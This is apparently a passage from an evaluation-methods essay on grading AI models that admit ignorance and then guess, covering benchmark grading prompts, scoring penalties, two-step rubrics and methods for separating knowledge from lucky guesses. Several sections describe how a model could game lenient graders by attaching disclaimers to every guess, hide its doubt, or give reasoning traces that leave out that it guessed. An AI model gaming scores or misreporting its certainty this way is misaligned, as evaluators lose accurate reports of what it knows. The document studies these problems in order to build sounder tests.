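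Their prompt also marks invented excuses as incorrect, such as a claim that the names of Obama's children are usually hidden. That is reasonable, but the grader must be able to tell which excuses are invented. SimpleQA's grader and its two revisions receive the question, the reference answer and the reply, but no source document, so they can't check whether the handbook really omits the answer. They would also accept the false statement "The handbook gives five days" because the figure matches the reference answer.

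Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a blunter grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. The grader must mark any attempt at an answer, including a random guess, right or wrong, and ignore explanations and expressions of doubt. This suits their study because they measure doubt separately, by having other language models rate how confident a sentence sounds from 0 to 100. The rating prompt puts random guesses near 0 and firm statements that the information is insufficient near 100. A reply that admits ignorance and then guesses contains both, and the prompt doesn't specify which should count for more.

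The correctness prompt may also let vague guesses pass. It accepts a reply that "covers" the correct answer, and "somewhere between one and ten days" arguably covers a correct answer of five days.

*AbstentionBench* grades abstention and correctness separately. One judge decides only whether a reply is an abstention. An answer given "without sufficiently expressing caveats or uncertainty" doesn't count as one, but the prompt doesn't define how much is sufficient. If the answer to a question changes over time, an approximate answer with a disclaimer can count as abstaining. The judge would therefore probably label the study leave guess an abstention, and it should do so whether or not five is right, because under the prompt accuracy does not matter for this label. A second judge grades correctness, but only on questions that have an answer, so a lucky guess on a question marked unanswerable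 gets no credit for being right.

This design has weaknesses too. The researchers who checked the first judge by hand could label a reply a partial abstention, but the judge has to answer yes or no. Its prompt also includes the reference answers and whether the model was supposed to abstain, which may make it more likely to find an abstention where one was expected. The prompt includes a warning that this information can be noisy, followed by an instruction to rely mostly on the question and the reference answers. The mention of the reference answers in that instruction is surely a slip for the model's answer.

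FACTS Grounding, a test from Google DeepMind and Google Research, has the strictest rule. It gives a model a document and a request, with an instruction to answer from the document alone (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). A single informative claim that the prompt doesn't support makes the whole reply "not accurate", even if the claim is true, because knowledge from training doesn't count as support. "Five days" would therefore fail even though the company does grant five days, and the rule as described makes no exception for a labelled guess.

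The table shows the verdicts that follow from the wording of these instructions for the guess about study leave and for a reply that lists two figures. A language model applying the instructions could reach different verdicts.

| Grading instructions | "The handbook does not say, but my guess is five days": five is right | The same reply: five is wrong | "Five or ten, I'm not sure": five is right |
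|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, by Wei and colleagues | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| SimpleQA Verified, by Haas and colleagues | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| KoSimpleQA, by Ko and colleagues | Correct by its example, incorrect by its added rule | Incorrect | Not attempted by its example, incorrect by its added rule |
| Prompt by Yeh and colleagues | Correct | Incorrect | Probably correct |
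| *AbstentionBench*, first judge | Probably an abstention | Probably an abstention | Probably an abstention |
| FACTS Grounding, by Jacovi and colleagues | Not accurate | Not accurate | Not accurate |

### When a disclaimer becomes free insurance

The worst way to grade an admit-then-guess reply is to mark it correct when the guess is right and "not attempted" when the guess is wrong. No prompt in the table explicitly sets this rule, but it can easily happen by accident. A simple script might mark every reply that contains the reference answer as correct, then search only the rest for phrases such as "I don't know". A researcher could get the same result by using SimpleQA's grader to find correct answers and AbstentionBench's judge to sort the rest. A lenient grader can also produce it, as the Puccini reply shows.

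With an error penalty of L = 3, the study leave guess averages −2.2 points without an admission. With the admission, and a grader that excuses the miss, it averages

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0 = +0.2

The admission adds 2.4 points, although the model has no more information. It also raises the score when the model is fairly sure. An answer with a 90% chance of being right averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points without the admission and 0.9 with it.

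In general, a disclaimer adds L(1 − p) to the average score, where L is the error penalty and p is the chance of being right. This gain is positive unless the model is certain, so the best strategy is to answer every question and add a disclaimer each time. The average score then equals plain accuracy, and the error penalty has no effect.

The distortion is large over a whole test. Consider again the model that knows 40 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest, getting 52 right and 48 wrong. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it scores 52 − 144 = −92. If it adds "I'm not certain, but" to every answer and the grader counts the 48 misses as not attempted, it scores 52. A model with the same knowledge that abstains on the 60 it doesn't know scores 40. The guessing model therefore ranks above the abstaining one and appears never to hallucinate.

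SimpleQA's F-score doesn't prevent this problem, because it also depends on how many answers count as attempts. The guessing model scores 52% if the grader counts its wrong guesses as attempts and 68% if the grader doesn't, while the cautious model scores 57%.

A grader does damage even if it excuses only some wrong answers. If it excuses a share e of the wrong answers that come with a disclaimer, the penalty for each is effectively L(1 − e). With L = 3 and half of these answers excused, the penalty is 1.5, and the correctness threshold falls from 75% to 60%. If the grader excuses nine in ten, the threshold falls to about 23%, and a guess like the one about study leave almost breaks even.

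The opposite mistake is to mark every labelled guess wrong, as KoSimpleQA's added rule does if a grader takes it literally. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then averages 0.6 points without a label and −3 with one. A model trained on such scores would learn to hide its doubt. This table compares the possible treatments, with a penalty of 3 throughout:

| Treatment of a labelled guess | 20% chance of being right | 90% chance of being right |
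|---|---|---|
| Credit hits, penalise misses | −2.2 | +0.6 |
| Credit hits, excuse misses | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Count both as abstentions | 0 | 0 |
| Count both as errors | −3 | −3 |
| For comparison: the same answer without a label | −2.2 | +0.6 |

### Should a labelled guess earn credit?

One argument for full credit is that the employee asked for a number, received the right one, and was told that it was a guess. OpenAI's 2025 guidelines also rank a hedged right answer above no answer. Withholding credit would give a bare "Five days" a better mark than the more honest answer that labels it a guess. But anyone who gives full credit for right guesses must also penalise wrong ones in full, or models could avoid penalties by labelling their answers as guesses.

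Giving full credit for a correct guess has two drawbacks, even when the grader penalises wrong guesses. It counts lucky guesses as successes. It also gives the same marks to "Five days" and "My guess is five days", so a test meant to encourage admissions of ignorance would not reward them.

The argument for giving no credit is that the test measures whether the supplied material supports the answer. Under Jacovi and colleagues' rule, a model can't pass by using prior knowledge or a lucky guess to supply something the document omits. This is the right standard for an employer who restricts the assistant to the handbook.

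The sentence "my guess is five days" should still need support from the document, even though it could be read as describing a guess rather than the company's policy. FACTS Grounding exempts claims that need no support, but if phrasing a claim as a guess were enough to exempt it, a model could exempt its whole reply by putting "my guess is" in front of every sentence.

The rule works less well for an assistant that is free to use other sources. It gives a labelled guess the same verdict as an invented quotation from the handbook, although only the quotation misleads the employee. "Not supported" would also describe the fault better than "not accurate", since the guess may be true.

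FACTS Grounding also has to be changed before it can be applied to unanswerable questions, because Jacovi and colleagues use only requests that the document can satisfy. They disqualify replies that avoid the request and count them as inaccurate. An example is a summary that says only that a company "faced challenges" in a quarter when the user asked for the reasons. A bare "The handbook does not say" could be disqualified too, so anyone who uses this rule for unanswerable questions has to tell the judge that such a reply satisfies the request if it is true.

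Another option is to count the labelled guess as an abstention and ignore the number, as AbstentionBench's first judge probably would. With a penalty of 3, this gives the model a sensible incentive to label any answer below the 75% confidence threshold as a guess.

However, a model then loses no points for attaching a wild guess to every abstention, and some employees will act on those guesses. AbstentionBench also focuses on recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. A model could raise its recall by adding caveats to everything it wrote, but this would lower its precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate, so readers need both figures.

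Partial credit is a compromise that rewards the label without making it free. Suppose that a labelled guess earns 0.5 points if right and loses 0.5 if wrong, while a plain answer still earns 1 or loses 3. With probability p of being right, the labelled guess averages

0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5

and the plain answer averages

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

The labelled guess scores better than abstaining when p is above 50%. The plain answer scores better than the labelled guess when 4p − 3 is greater than p − 0.5, so p must be above about 83%. The model should therefore abstain below 50%, label its answer between 50% and 83%, and answer plainly above that. Scores based on a stated percentage work the same way, with finer steps. The study leave guess averages −0.3, so the model should omit it. However, the examiner has to choose two more numbers, and the grader has to decide which hedges count as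 a label, which is unclear for a reply like "I think it's five days".

Scoring the admission and the guess separately preserves the most information. One column records whether the model correctly said that the handbook doesn't give the answer, and another records whether its guess was right. A reader who cares about support from the handbook can use the first column alone, and one who cares about the employee's chance of getting the right number can use both.

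*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), from Google researchers, already does something similar for questions about images. It records whether a reply covers the essential facts and, separately, whether it avoids contradicting known facts. Gemini 3 Pro passed the coverage check on 68% of questions and the contradiction check on 57%, while GPT-5 passed them on 60% and 65%. Gemini passed both checks on 46% of questions and GPT-5 on 44%. These similar combined scores hide that Gemini tends to include more and GPT-5 tends to make fewer errors.

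Separate scores are the best choice for testing how models handle gaps, because people who disagree about credit can still use the same results, but they don't produce a ranking. If the test must produce a single number, the simplest defensible rule is to give full credit for correct guesses and full penalties for wrong ones. Partial credit is better if the test is also meant to reward models for labeling their guesses.

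### Grading in two steps

A grader is most likely to excuse wrong answers when it decides in one step both whether the model answered and whether the answer was right. Splitting the decision into two steps prevents this. In the first, the grader sees the question and the reply but not the reference answer, and writes down the value the reply commits to, or "none". In the second, a grader sees the question, that value and the reference answer, and decides whether the two match. It never sees the disclaimers, and it can't return "not attempted".

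If the reply is "The handbook does not say, but my guess is five days", the first step records "five days". If the reference answer is six days, the second step marks the reply wrong, and nobody can use its opening admission to reclassify it as an abstention. If the guess had been "one working week", the first step would record those words and the second would decide whether they mean five days.

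In a third, separate step, the grader compares the reply's statement about the handbook with the handbook itself and records the statement as true, false or absent. This catches both an invented "The handbook gives five days" and a false "The handbook does not say" from a model that missed the right page.

Before the test, the examiner has to decide whether to grade the model's first stated decision or its final answer. This matters for a reply such as "I can't answer that from the handbook. If you want a number, I'd say five." If the first decision counts, the model has abstained, and the five earns nothing, right or wrong. If the final answer counts, the model has answered five and gains or loses points accordingly. Either rule is fair if the examiner applies it to right and wrong guesses alike.

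In ordinary conversation, it is better to grade the final answer, because that is the figure the employee is likely to take away. Grading the first decision suits a test that asks the model to declare whether it will answer before it sees any invitation to guess. It would be unfair in a free-form reply, where a model may open with a caution and then find good evidence. For example, "I'm not sure the handbook covers this, but page 12 gives five days" is an ordinary supported answer if page 12 gives that figure.

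An examiner who has to keep a single-prompt grader can test it for the same fault by grading a set of replies twice, once with five as the reference answer and once with six. A reply's grade may change between correct and incorrect, but it should never change between either of those and not attempted. SimpleQA's rule for vague numbers would probably fail this test, because "around five days" would be correct with five as the reference answer and could be not attempted with six. Some changes will come from randomness in the grader, so it helps to run each version several times.

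Grading in two steps takes more work than grading in one and adds a source of error, since the first grader can extract the wrong value. The first grader also has to judge how precise an answer needs to be without seeing the reference answer, so the question should state the required form, such as a whole number of days.

### Separate fields for the answer and the guess

The examiner has much less to interpret if the model has to fill in two fields. The "answer" field contains a number if the model commits to one, and "none" otherwise. The "best guess" field always contains a number. For study leave, the model would enter "none" and "five". With a penalty of 3, the examiner scores only the answer field, which gets 0 points here, and records the guess in a separate column, where a wrong guess loses no points.

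Wei and colleagues studied confidence with a best-guess prompt that has no field for declining to answer. Adding one separates what the model would assert from what it would say if it had to answer.

The two models that each know 40 answers out of 100 get different scores in free text because only one of them guesses. With two fields, both should get 40 right in the answer field and about 52 right in the guess field, if they follow the instructions. Any remaining differences in score are then more likely to reflect knowledge than willingness to guess.

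The examiner should score the answer field and the guess field separately. If a question counts as right when either field matches, but only errors in the answer field lose points, wrong guesses again lose no points. The model can then maximize its score by entering "none" in every answer field and putting its real answers in the guess field. Asking for the guess in a second message, once the answer is final, is also safer, because the request can't then influence the decision to abstain.

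The main limitation of the form is that people don't ask questions this way. A model that separates its answer from its guess on the form may still mix them in conversation, and a test that requires a guess can't measure how often the model would have volunteered one. A thorough test would use free-text replies to measure what users would read and the form to measure what the model can produce.

### A short rubric with worked verdicts

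This rubric is for free-text replies to questions with a single short answer. It grades the final answer, giving full credit if it is correct and a penalty of 3 if it is wrong.

1. Read the reply without the reference answer, and write down the one value it finally gives. If there isn't one, write "none".
2. Ignore doubt. "My guess is", "possibly" and "I don't know, but" do not turn an answer into an abstention.
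3. Treat a disclaimer after the answer like a disclaimer before it. Only a clear withdrawal, such as "ignore that", cancels an answer.
4. If the reply lists several values, record one only if the reply picks it as the most likely.
5. Read "around five" as five. Record "none" for a range or a minimum, unless the question asked for one.
6. Now look at the reference answer. Give 1 point for a match, −3 for a mismatch and 0 for "none".
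7. In a separate column, record whether any statement about the handbook is true.

The verdicts below assume that the handbook is silent:

| Reply | Value recorded | Points if the reference is five | Points if it is six | Statement about the handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The handbook does not say." | None | 0 | 0 | True |
| "The handbook does not say, but my guess is five days." | Five | +1 | −3 | True |
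| "Five days, though the handbook does not actually say." | Five | +1 | −3 | True |
| "Five days. No, ignore that, I have no basis for it." | None | 0 | 0 | Absent |
| "It could be five or six days. I can't tell which." | None | 0 | 0 | Absent |
| "Five or six days, more likely six." | Six | −3 | +1 | Absent |
| "Around five days." | Five | +1 | −3 | Absent |
| "At least three days." | None | 0 | 0 | Absent |
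| "The handbook gives five days." | Five | +1 | −3 | False |

The list "five or six" earns no credit in either case, although it contains the reference answer in both. If lists earned credit, a model could get it by naming every plausible figure. The rule is still a little harsh, since narrowing the answer to two figures may help the employee. Marking lists incorrect, as SimpleQA's original template does, would be harsher, because a model that had narrowed the answer down would score below one that gave no answer.

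The invented claim about the handbook earns a full point if the figure is five, and only the last column records the problem. An employer who wants answers strictly from the handbook should change rule 6 so that any value the handbook doesn't support scores −3. Both the invented claim and the honest guess would then lose points, as a ban on outside answers implies.

Some replies will still be hard to label. "Most employers give five days, but I can't say what yours gives" doesn't say what this employer gives, so the grader should record "none". But many employees would assume they get five days, and a model that had learned to avoid penalties might phrase all its guesses this way. An examiner who starts to see many such replies can count the figure as an answer instead, but should then regrade all of them, including those where the figure was right.

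## Telling knowledge from luck in a correct answer

"Five days" earns a full point under these rules if the company grants five days, however the model arrived at that figure. The company's leave policy may have been on a careers page in the training data, or the model may have guessed five because a working week has five days. The answer is the same either way, so one correct reply can't show whether the model knew.

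A correct reply is still some evidence of knowledge, and we can calculate how much with Bayes' rule. Suppose a model always gives the right figure when it knows it, and is right one time in five when it guesses. A correct reply then multiplies the odds that the model knew by 1/0.2 = 5. If the odds were even before the reply, they become 5:1, a chance of about 83%. But if the model knows only one in ten facts of this kind, the odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a chance of about 36%. An examiner who wants a firmer conclusion needs other evidence, and the easiest to get is the wording of the reply.

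### What the wording reveals

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether hedging shows that a model is guessing. They wrote a second version of each of 142 factual questions, leaving out the person or thing it was about but keeping the same answer key. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Nobody can know the answer to the shorter question, but a model can assume it refers to a famous chief and be right. Five open models answered both versions. The results count replies that only ask for clarification as abstentions, so some replies had to be relabelled after the first round of grading.

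| | Complete question | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Errors among attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Share of right answers with a hedge | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| Share of wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |

The models answered two thirds of the incomplete questions, and nearly half of those answers were right. Many of the correct answers must have involved some luck, since the model had to choose a subject for the question, though some of the shortened questions still narrowed the answer down a lot. About five in six of the correct answers carried no hedge. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions stated what the model had assumed or noted that something was missing.

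Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Sadi and colleagues summarise how well hedging separated right from wrong answers with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same kind of score that Tao and colleagues used for hedges. For a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, it is the probability that the wrong one has the more doubtful wording, with ties counting as half. The models hedged 24.7% of all wrong answers and 11.1% of all right ones. Only the wrong answer has a hedge in 0.247 × 0.889 = 22% of pairs, only the right one in 0.111 × 0.753 = 8%, and the remaining 70% are ties. That gives

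0.22 + 0.70/2 = 0.57

The reported figure of 0.56 comes from a scale with three levels of doubt instead of two. The middle level included words such as "likely", so some of the "unhedged" answers expressed mild doubt. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and none was proprietary. Still, a grader who treated unhedged answers as known would be wrong very often.

Asking a model whether it knows an answer is not a reliable way to tell if it does. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it didn't know when it was first asked whether it knew the answer. In another example, the model said it didn't know when asked the question directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

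Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared a model's stated confidence with the probability it puts on its chosen option. Each model answered a four-option version of SimpleQA and, in a separate request, rated its confidence in its answer from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the probabilities did. Both measures predicted when a model would abstain, but neither captured all the information in its internal activations just before it answered. So a model can have a usable signal of its own uncertainty that its stated confidence mostly fails to convey.

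### Correcting for chance across a set

An examiner can estimate how many right answers in a set were lucky without identifying which ones. Let k be the share of questions the model knows, g the share of its guesses that are right, and s the share of all questions it gets right. If the model answers every question, then

s = k + (1 − k)g

because it gets the known questions right and hits a fraction g of the others. Solving for k gives

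k = (s − g)/(1 − g)

If a model answers 30% of questions correctly and its guesses are right 20% of the time, the share it answers from knowledge is k = (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 12.5%. Out of 100 questions, 12.5 correct answers come from knowledge and 17.5, more than half of the total, come from lucky guesses.

The formula needs adjusting if the model sometimes abstains. Each wrong guess then implies g/(1 − g) lucky ones, so the share known is

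k = s − w × g/(1 − g)

where w is the share answered wrongly. Suppose the model gets 30% right and 30% wrong, and abstains on 40%. With g at 20%, it knew 30 − 30 × 0.25 = 22.5%, well above the 12.5% that the simpler formula would give. On a multiple-choice test with n options and blind guessing, g/(1 − g) equals 1/(n − 1), which is the old exam deduction. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, uses the deduction. *MuseBench* (2026), a test about audiovisual art, uses the simpler formula question by question, because its questions have different numbers of options.

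Both formulas assume that the model answers every known question correctly. If it gets 5% of them wrong, the denominator becomes 0.95 − g and the first estimate rises from 12.5% to 13.3%.

They also make a more important assumption, that the model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that can rule out two of four options on every question and picks at random between the other two gets half right. With g at 25%, the formula gives a third as the share of answers it knows, although it doesn't know any of them outright.

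The estimate depends heavily on g. With 30% correct, a guess rate of 10% implies that the model knew 22% of the answers, and a guess rate of 25% implies that it knew only 7%. Chance adds more uncertainty because, with 200 questions, the standard error of s is about 3.2 points. Dividing by 0.8 makes it about 4 points for k, so the true value behind the 12.5% estimate could easily be 8% or 17%.

The guessing rate g may be higher than one divided by the number of options. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) points out that flaws in the questions, such as telltale patterns in the options, let models beat random choice without knowing the answer. We can instead measure the rate by forcing the model to guess without the documents, but the result may include knowledge. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested six frontier models this way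 and told them to choose randomly on yes/no questions if unsure. They got more than half of these questions right, evidently because they remembered some of the facts. A rate measured this way is suitable for estimating what the documents contributed, but not everything the model knows, because it counts remembered facts as luck.

Graders can check the correction by testing a program that has no relevant knowledge, whose corrected score should be about zero. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, did this with a baseline that isn't a language model. After correction, the baseline scored 4.3% and −0.2% on the test's first two levels, but 6.2% on the third, because one type of question there accepted answers within too wide a margin.

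### Asking again

To judge a single answer, the examiner can ask the same question in several fresh conversations, so that the model can't see its earlier replies, and count how often the answer recurs. The model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, has to be above zero. Otherwise the replies will be nearly identical whether or not the model knows the answer.

Suppose a model repeats a known answer 95% of the time and a guess 20% of the time. Each match multiplies the odds that it knew the answer by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, and three matches multiply them by about 107. If the odds started even, they are now about 107 to 1, or a probability of about 99%.

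This works only if the model's guesses vary. The 20% here is the chance that a guess repeats itself, which can be far higher than its chance of being right. A model that associates study leave with a working week may reply "five" for every employer in the world, and be right about one in five of them. Starting from even odds, three matches then mean much less:

| How often a guess recurs | Chance that the model knew after three matches |
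|---|---|
| 20% | 99% |
| 59% | 81% |
| 77% | 65% |
| 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 46% |

In the last row, three matches are slight evidence against knowledge, because the habitual guess recurs even more consistently than the known answer. Even a few such guesses make the test unreliable. If one guess in ten recurs every time and the others recur 20% of the time, the chance that the answer is known is 89% after three matches, and asking ten times instead of three doesn't raise it.

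Models can repeat the same unfounded answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers to each question from models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and looked for questions where all 15 gave the same wrong answer, even if the wording differed. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of fully consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

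High agreement was also a poor guide to correctness in Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, in which 53 people on a graduate course collected 265,000 samples. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate science questions, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples for 77% of the cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement less often, and was wrong in 36% of the cases where it did. Both models are now old, and the course didn't record their exact versions, but a smaller run with recorded versions gave similar results.

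Reasoning may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 59% to 77% for the 32-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro. If guesses recurred at those rates, as in the second and third rows of the table, three matches would be far weaker evidence with reasoning on. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the total number of misleading repeats may not have grown.

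The studies count repeated *wrong* answers. Repeated lucky guesses are harder to find because they look like knowledge, but we can estimate how many there are from the wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 60 questions consistently and gets 12 of them wrong. If consistent guesses are right one time in five, there is about one lucky guess for every four wrong ones, so about 3 of the 48 right answers were luck. This estimate is too high if some of the errors are false statements the model learned in training, because those weren't guesses.

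Repeating a multiple-choice question is more informative if the examiner shuffles the options, because some of the agreement Ding measured came from the position of an option. According to Althoubi, shuffling cut the accuracy of the majority answer in that study from 50% to 29%. Rewording the question helps if the guess depends on a phrase in it, but not if the model has a settled wrong belief. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) presented known medical mistakes in superficially different forms and found that more consistent models reproduced the mistakes more often, after allowing for their medical knowledge. Within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict where the mistakes would occur.

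A second model is a better check when it tends to make different errors from the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. But Ding found that GPT and the two smaller Claude models he tested chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain, which is a reason for caution. For study leave, a second model is probably of little use, because the link between leave and a five-day week is in every model's training data.

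### Semantic entropy and its successors

Counting matches is easy for a number but hard for sentences. "Five days" and "one working week" may mean the same thing, and a program that compares words would treat them as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by comparing meanings. Their method samples ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller program trained for that task. It then computes the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version this is

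−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group. If all ten replies mean "five days", the entropy is 0. If four mean five days, three mean ten, two mean three and one means two, it is 1.28. Ten different answers would give the maximum, 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In one of their examples, a model was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, so a correct answer was close to luck. A grader who saw only the correct answer would have given full credit, but the semantic entropy across the model's answers would have been high.

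Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for the ordinary entropy of the words. But the grouping can be wrong. In one case, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so the method treated a model as uncertain about a date it had right.

Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy was not meant to catch errors that a model repeats. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which proposes a replacement, gives an example in which five samples share the same wrong meaning and the entropy is zero. Tan and colleagues measured this weakness across four models and two question sets. Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but consistent errors with AUROCs of 0.36 to 0.54, which is around chance or worse.

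Many of the newer detectors read the model's internal activations instead of comparing its answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers trained on activations and 0.58 for semantic entropy. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, then trained a classifier on the activations of both models. This raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's consistent errors on the science questions from 0.73 to 0.83 when the classifier was trained on a different question set.

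These classifiers need labelled answers and access to the model's internals, and outside examiners of commercial systems rarely have that access. The training labels also count lucky guesses as correct, so the classifier learns to recognise answers that are likely to be right, which is only partly the same as recognising knowledge.

### Tracing the answer to its source

The previous tests check for signs of a stable answer, but an examiner who controls the supplied material can also test where the answer came from. Suppose one version of the handbook does give five days, and the model replies "five". The examiner removes the passage and asks again in a new conversation, then restores the passage with "five" changed to "eight" and asks a third time.

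| Reply with the passage removed | Reply with "eight" in the passage | Likely source of the original "five" |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention, or figures that vary | Eight | The passage |
| Five | Eight | The passage, though memory or habit would have produced the same figure |
| Five | Five | Memory or a habitual guess |

The replacement should be plausible but not a popular guess. "Ten" is a poor choice because a model might produce it without the handbook, and "400" might lead the model to disregard the handbook. The examiner also has to change every copy of the figure.

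Neither change can separate memory from a habitual guess, since the answer would stay "five" either way. A question whose answer is harder to guess, such as the exact date the policy began, separates them much better. If the original handbook has no study leave entry, the examiner can change a surrounding clue instead, for example by reducing compassionate leave from five days to three. If the model's answer for study leave also changes from five to three, it was copying the wrong entry.

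If a model abstains once the passage is removed, the result is also ambiguous. The model may still be able to produce the answer from its training, because documents affect whether a model attempts an answer at all. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on only 18.6% with them. With documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. The examiner can check by asking for a best guess in the run without the passage.

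The same study shows that correct answers can have different sources. Joren and colleagues read answers that were correct even though the supplied text was insufficient, and sorted them into eight types. Luck could explain a correct answer to a yes/no question, a question with few choices, or an ambiguous question whose intended meaning the model may have guessed.

Three other types combine the text with something else. In one, the text identifies *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* as a video game and states that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. In another, the text lists the actresses in a film, and the model has to remember which of them appeared in a certain television series. The third needs long chains of reasoning across several lists. None of these is a lucky guess, even though the text alone doesn't determine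 the answer.

The last two types are plain recall and labelling mistakes. Joren and colleagues consider recall the main explanation, but they don't report how many answers fell into each type. Labelling mistakes are possible because a language model decided which texts were insufficient, and its labels matched human ones on 93% of 115 test examples.

Memory can't explain all the correct answers that newer retrieval systems give. Kochergin and Konovalov tested a small model that got almost none of its questions right without the documents but many right with them, so neither memory nor blind luck explains the correct answers it gave with the documents.

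### Requests for a supporting quotation

An easier way to trace an answer is to ask the model to quote the sentence that supports it. The examiner first searches the handbook for that exact sentence, which catches invented quotations. A reader, or a second model that hasn't seen the answer, then decides what figure the sentence supports. For example, "Staff may take five days of compassionate leave" is a real quotation and contains the right number, but it doesn't support an answer of five days of study leave.

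A good quotation shows that the answer has support, but not that the model used it. The model could have guessed "five" and found the sentence only when asked. The employee can rely on the quotation either way, but a researcher may want to know whether the model would have answered correctly without luck. It helps to ask for the quotation before the answer, or to change the quoted sentence and ask again to see whether the answer changes.

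A missing quotation doesn't prove luck either. The model may have learned the legal minimum for holiday in training and have nothing in the handbook to quote. An answer that combines several passages needs a quotation from each, and the grader needs to check each step.

### Reading the reasoning trace

Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, a passage of working, before they reply. When asked about study leave, a model might write "The handbook has no entry. Most firms give about a week, so I'll say five" in its trace, then reply "You get five days". Anyone who reads this trace can see that the answer is a guess. But a trace can also leave out that the model guessed, or give reasons that make the guess look justified.

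In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 15,282 traces from 15 small open models. One label, "lucky guess", marked correct answers with wrong reasoning. Two others recorded whether the trace expressed doubt and whether the certainty it expressed matched the strength of its reasoning.

Expressed doubt alone was nearly useless for judging whether an answer was right. Models trained to reason expressed doubt in roughly 25–85% of their traces, depending on the benchmark, against 4–28% for comparable models without that training. Text traces with doubt were right 14 percentage points less often than those without, but hard questions produce both doubt and errors. To control for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight traces for each of 250 maths problems. For the reasoning version of the model, traces with doubt were then about as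 accurate as those without. For the ordinary version, they were 9 points less accurate.

Certainty that matched the reasoning distinguished sound reasoning from luck far better. It appeared in 95.9% of text traces with sound reasoning and 3.4% of lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are correct by definition, so this label did not merely record whether the answer was right.

However, GPT-4o assigned all the labels, and it saw the correct answer. Once it judged the reasoning bad, it may have marked the certainty as mismatched almost automatically. People who checked 120 traces agreed with GPT-4o on 95% of their decisions about six main labels, which makes gross errors unlikely. The definition of a lucky guess is a larger problem for telling knowledge from luck, since a model can remember an answer and then write a bad derivation for it.

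*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) takes a simpler approach based on counting phrases. It divides the number of hedges in a trace, such as "maybe", by one plus the number of checking phrases, such as "let me check", so hedges count for less when the trace also contains checking phrases. Across seven models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, this ratio predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.75. Combining it with the model's stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for semantic entropy, which needs ten samples instead of one.

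Answers whose traces contained no hedges were right 96% of the time, compared with about 80% for all answers. Pandey and colleagues didn't compare traces on the same question, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Nyandwi and colleagues. Models probably hedge least on easy questions, which they also tend to get right. Only a quarter of the answers had traces without hedges, and the share varied widely between models. It was 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had only 7 such answers out of 775, of which 4 were right. Anthropic and Google show users only a summary of the trace, which can leave out the hedges. The questions were also multiple choice with four options, so some of the 96% may have been lucky guesses.

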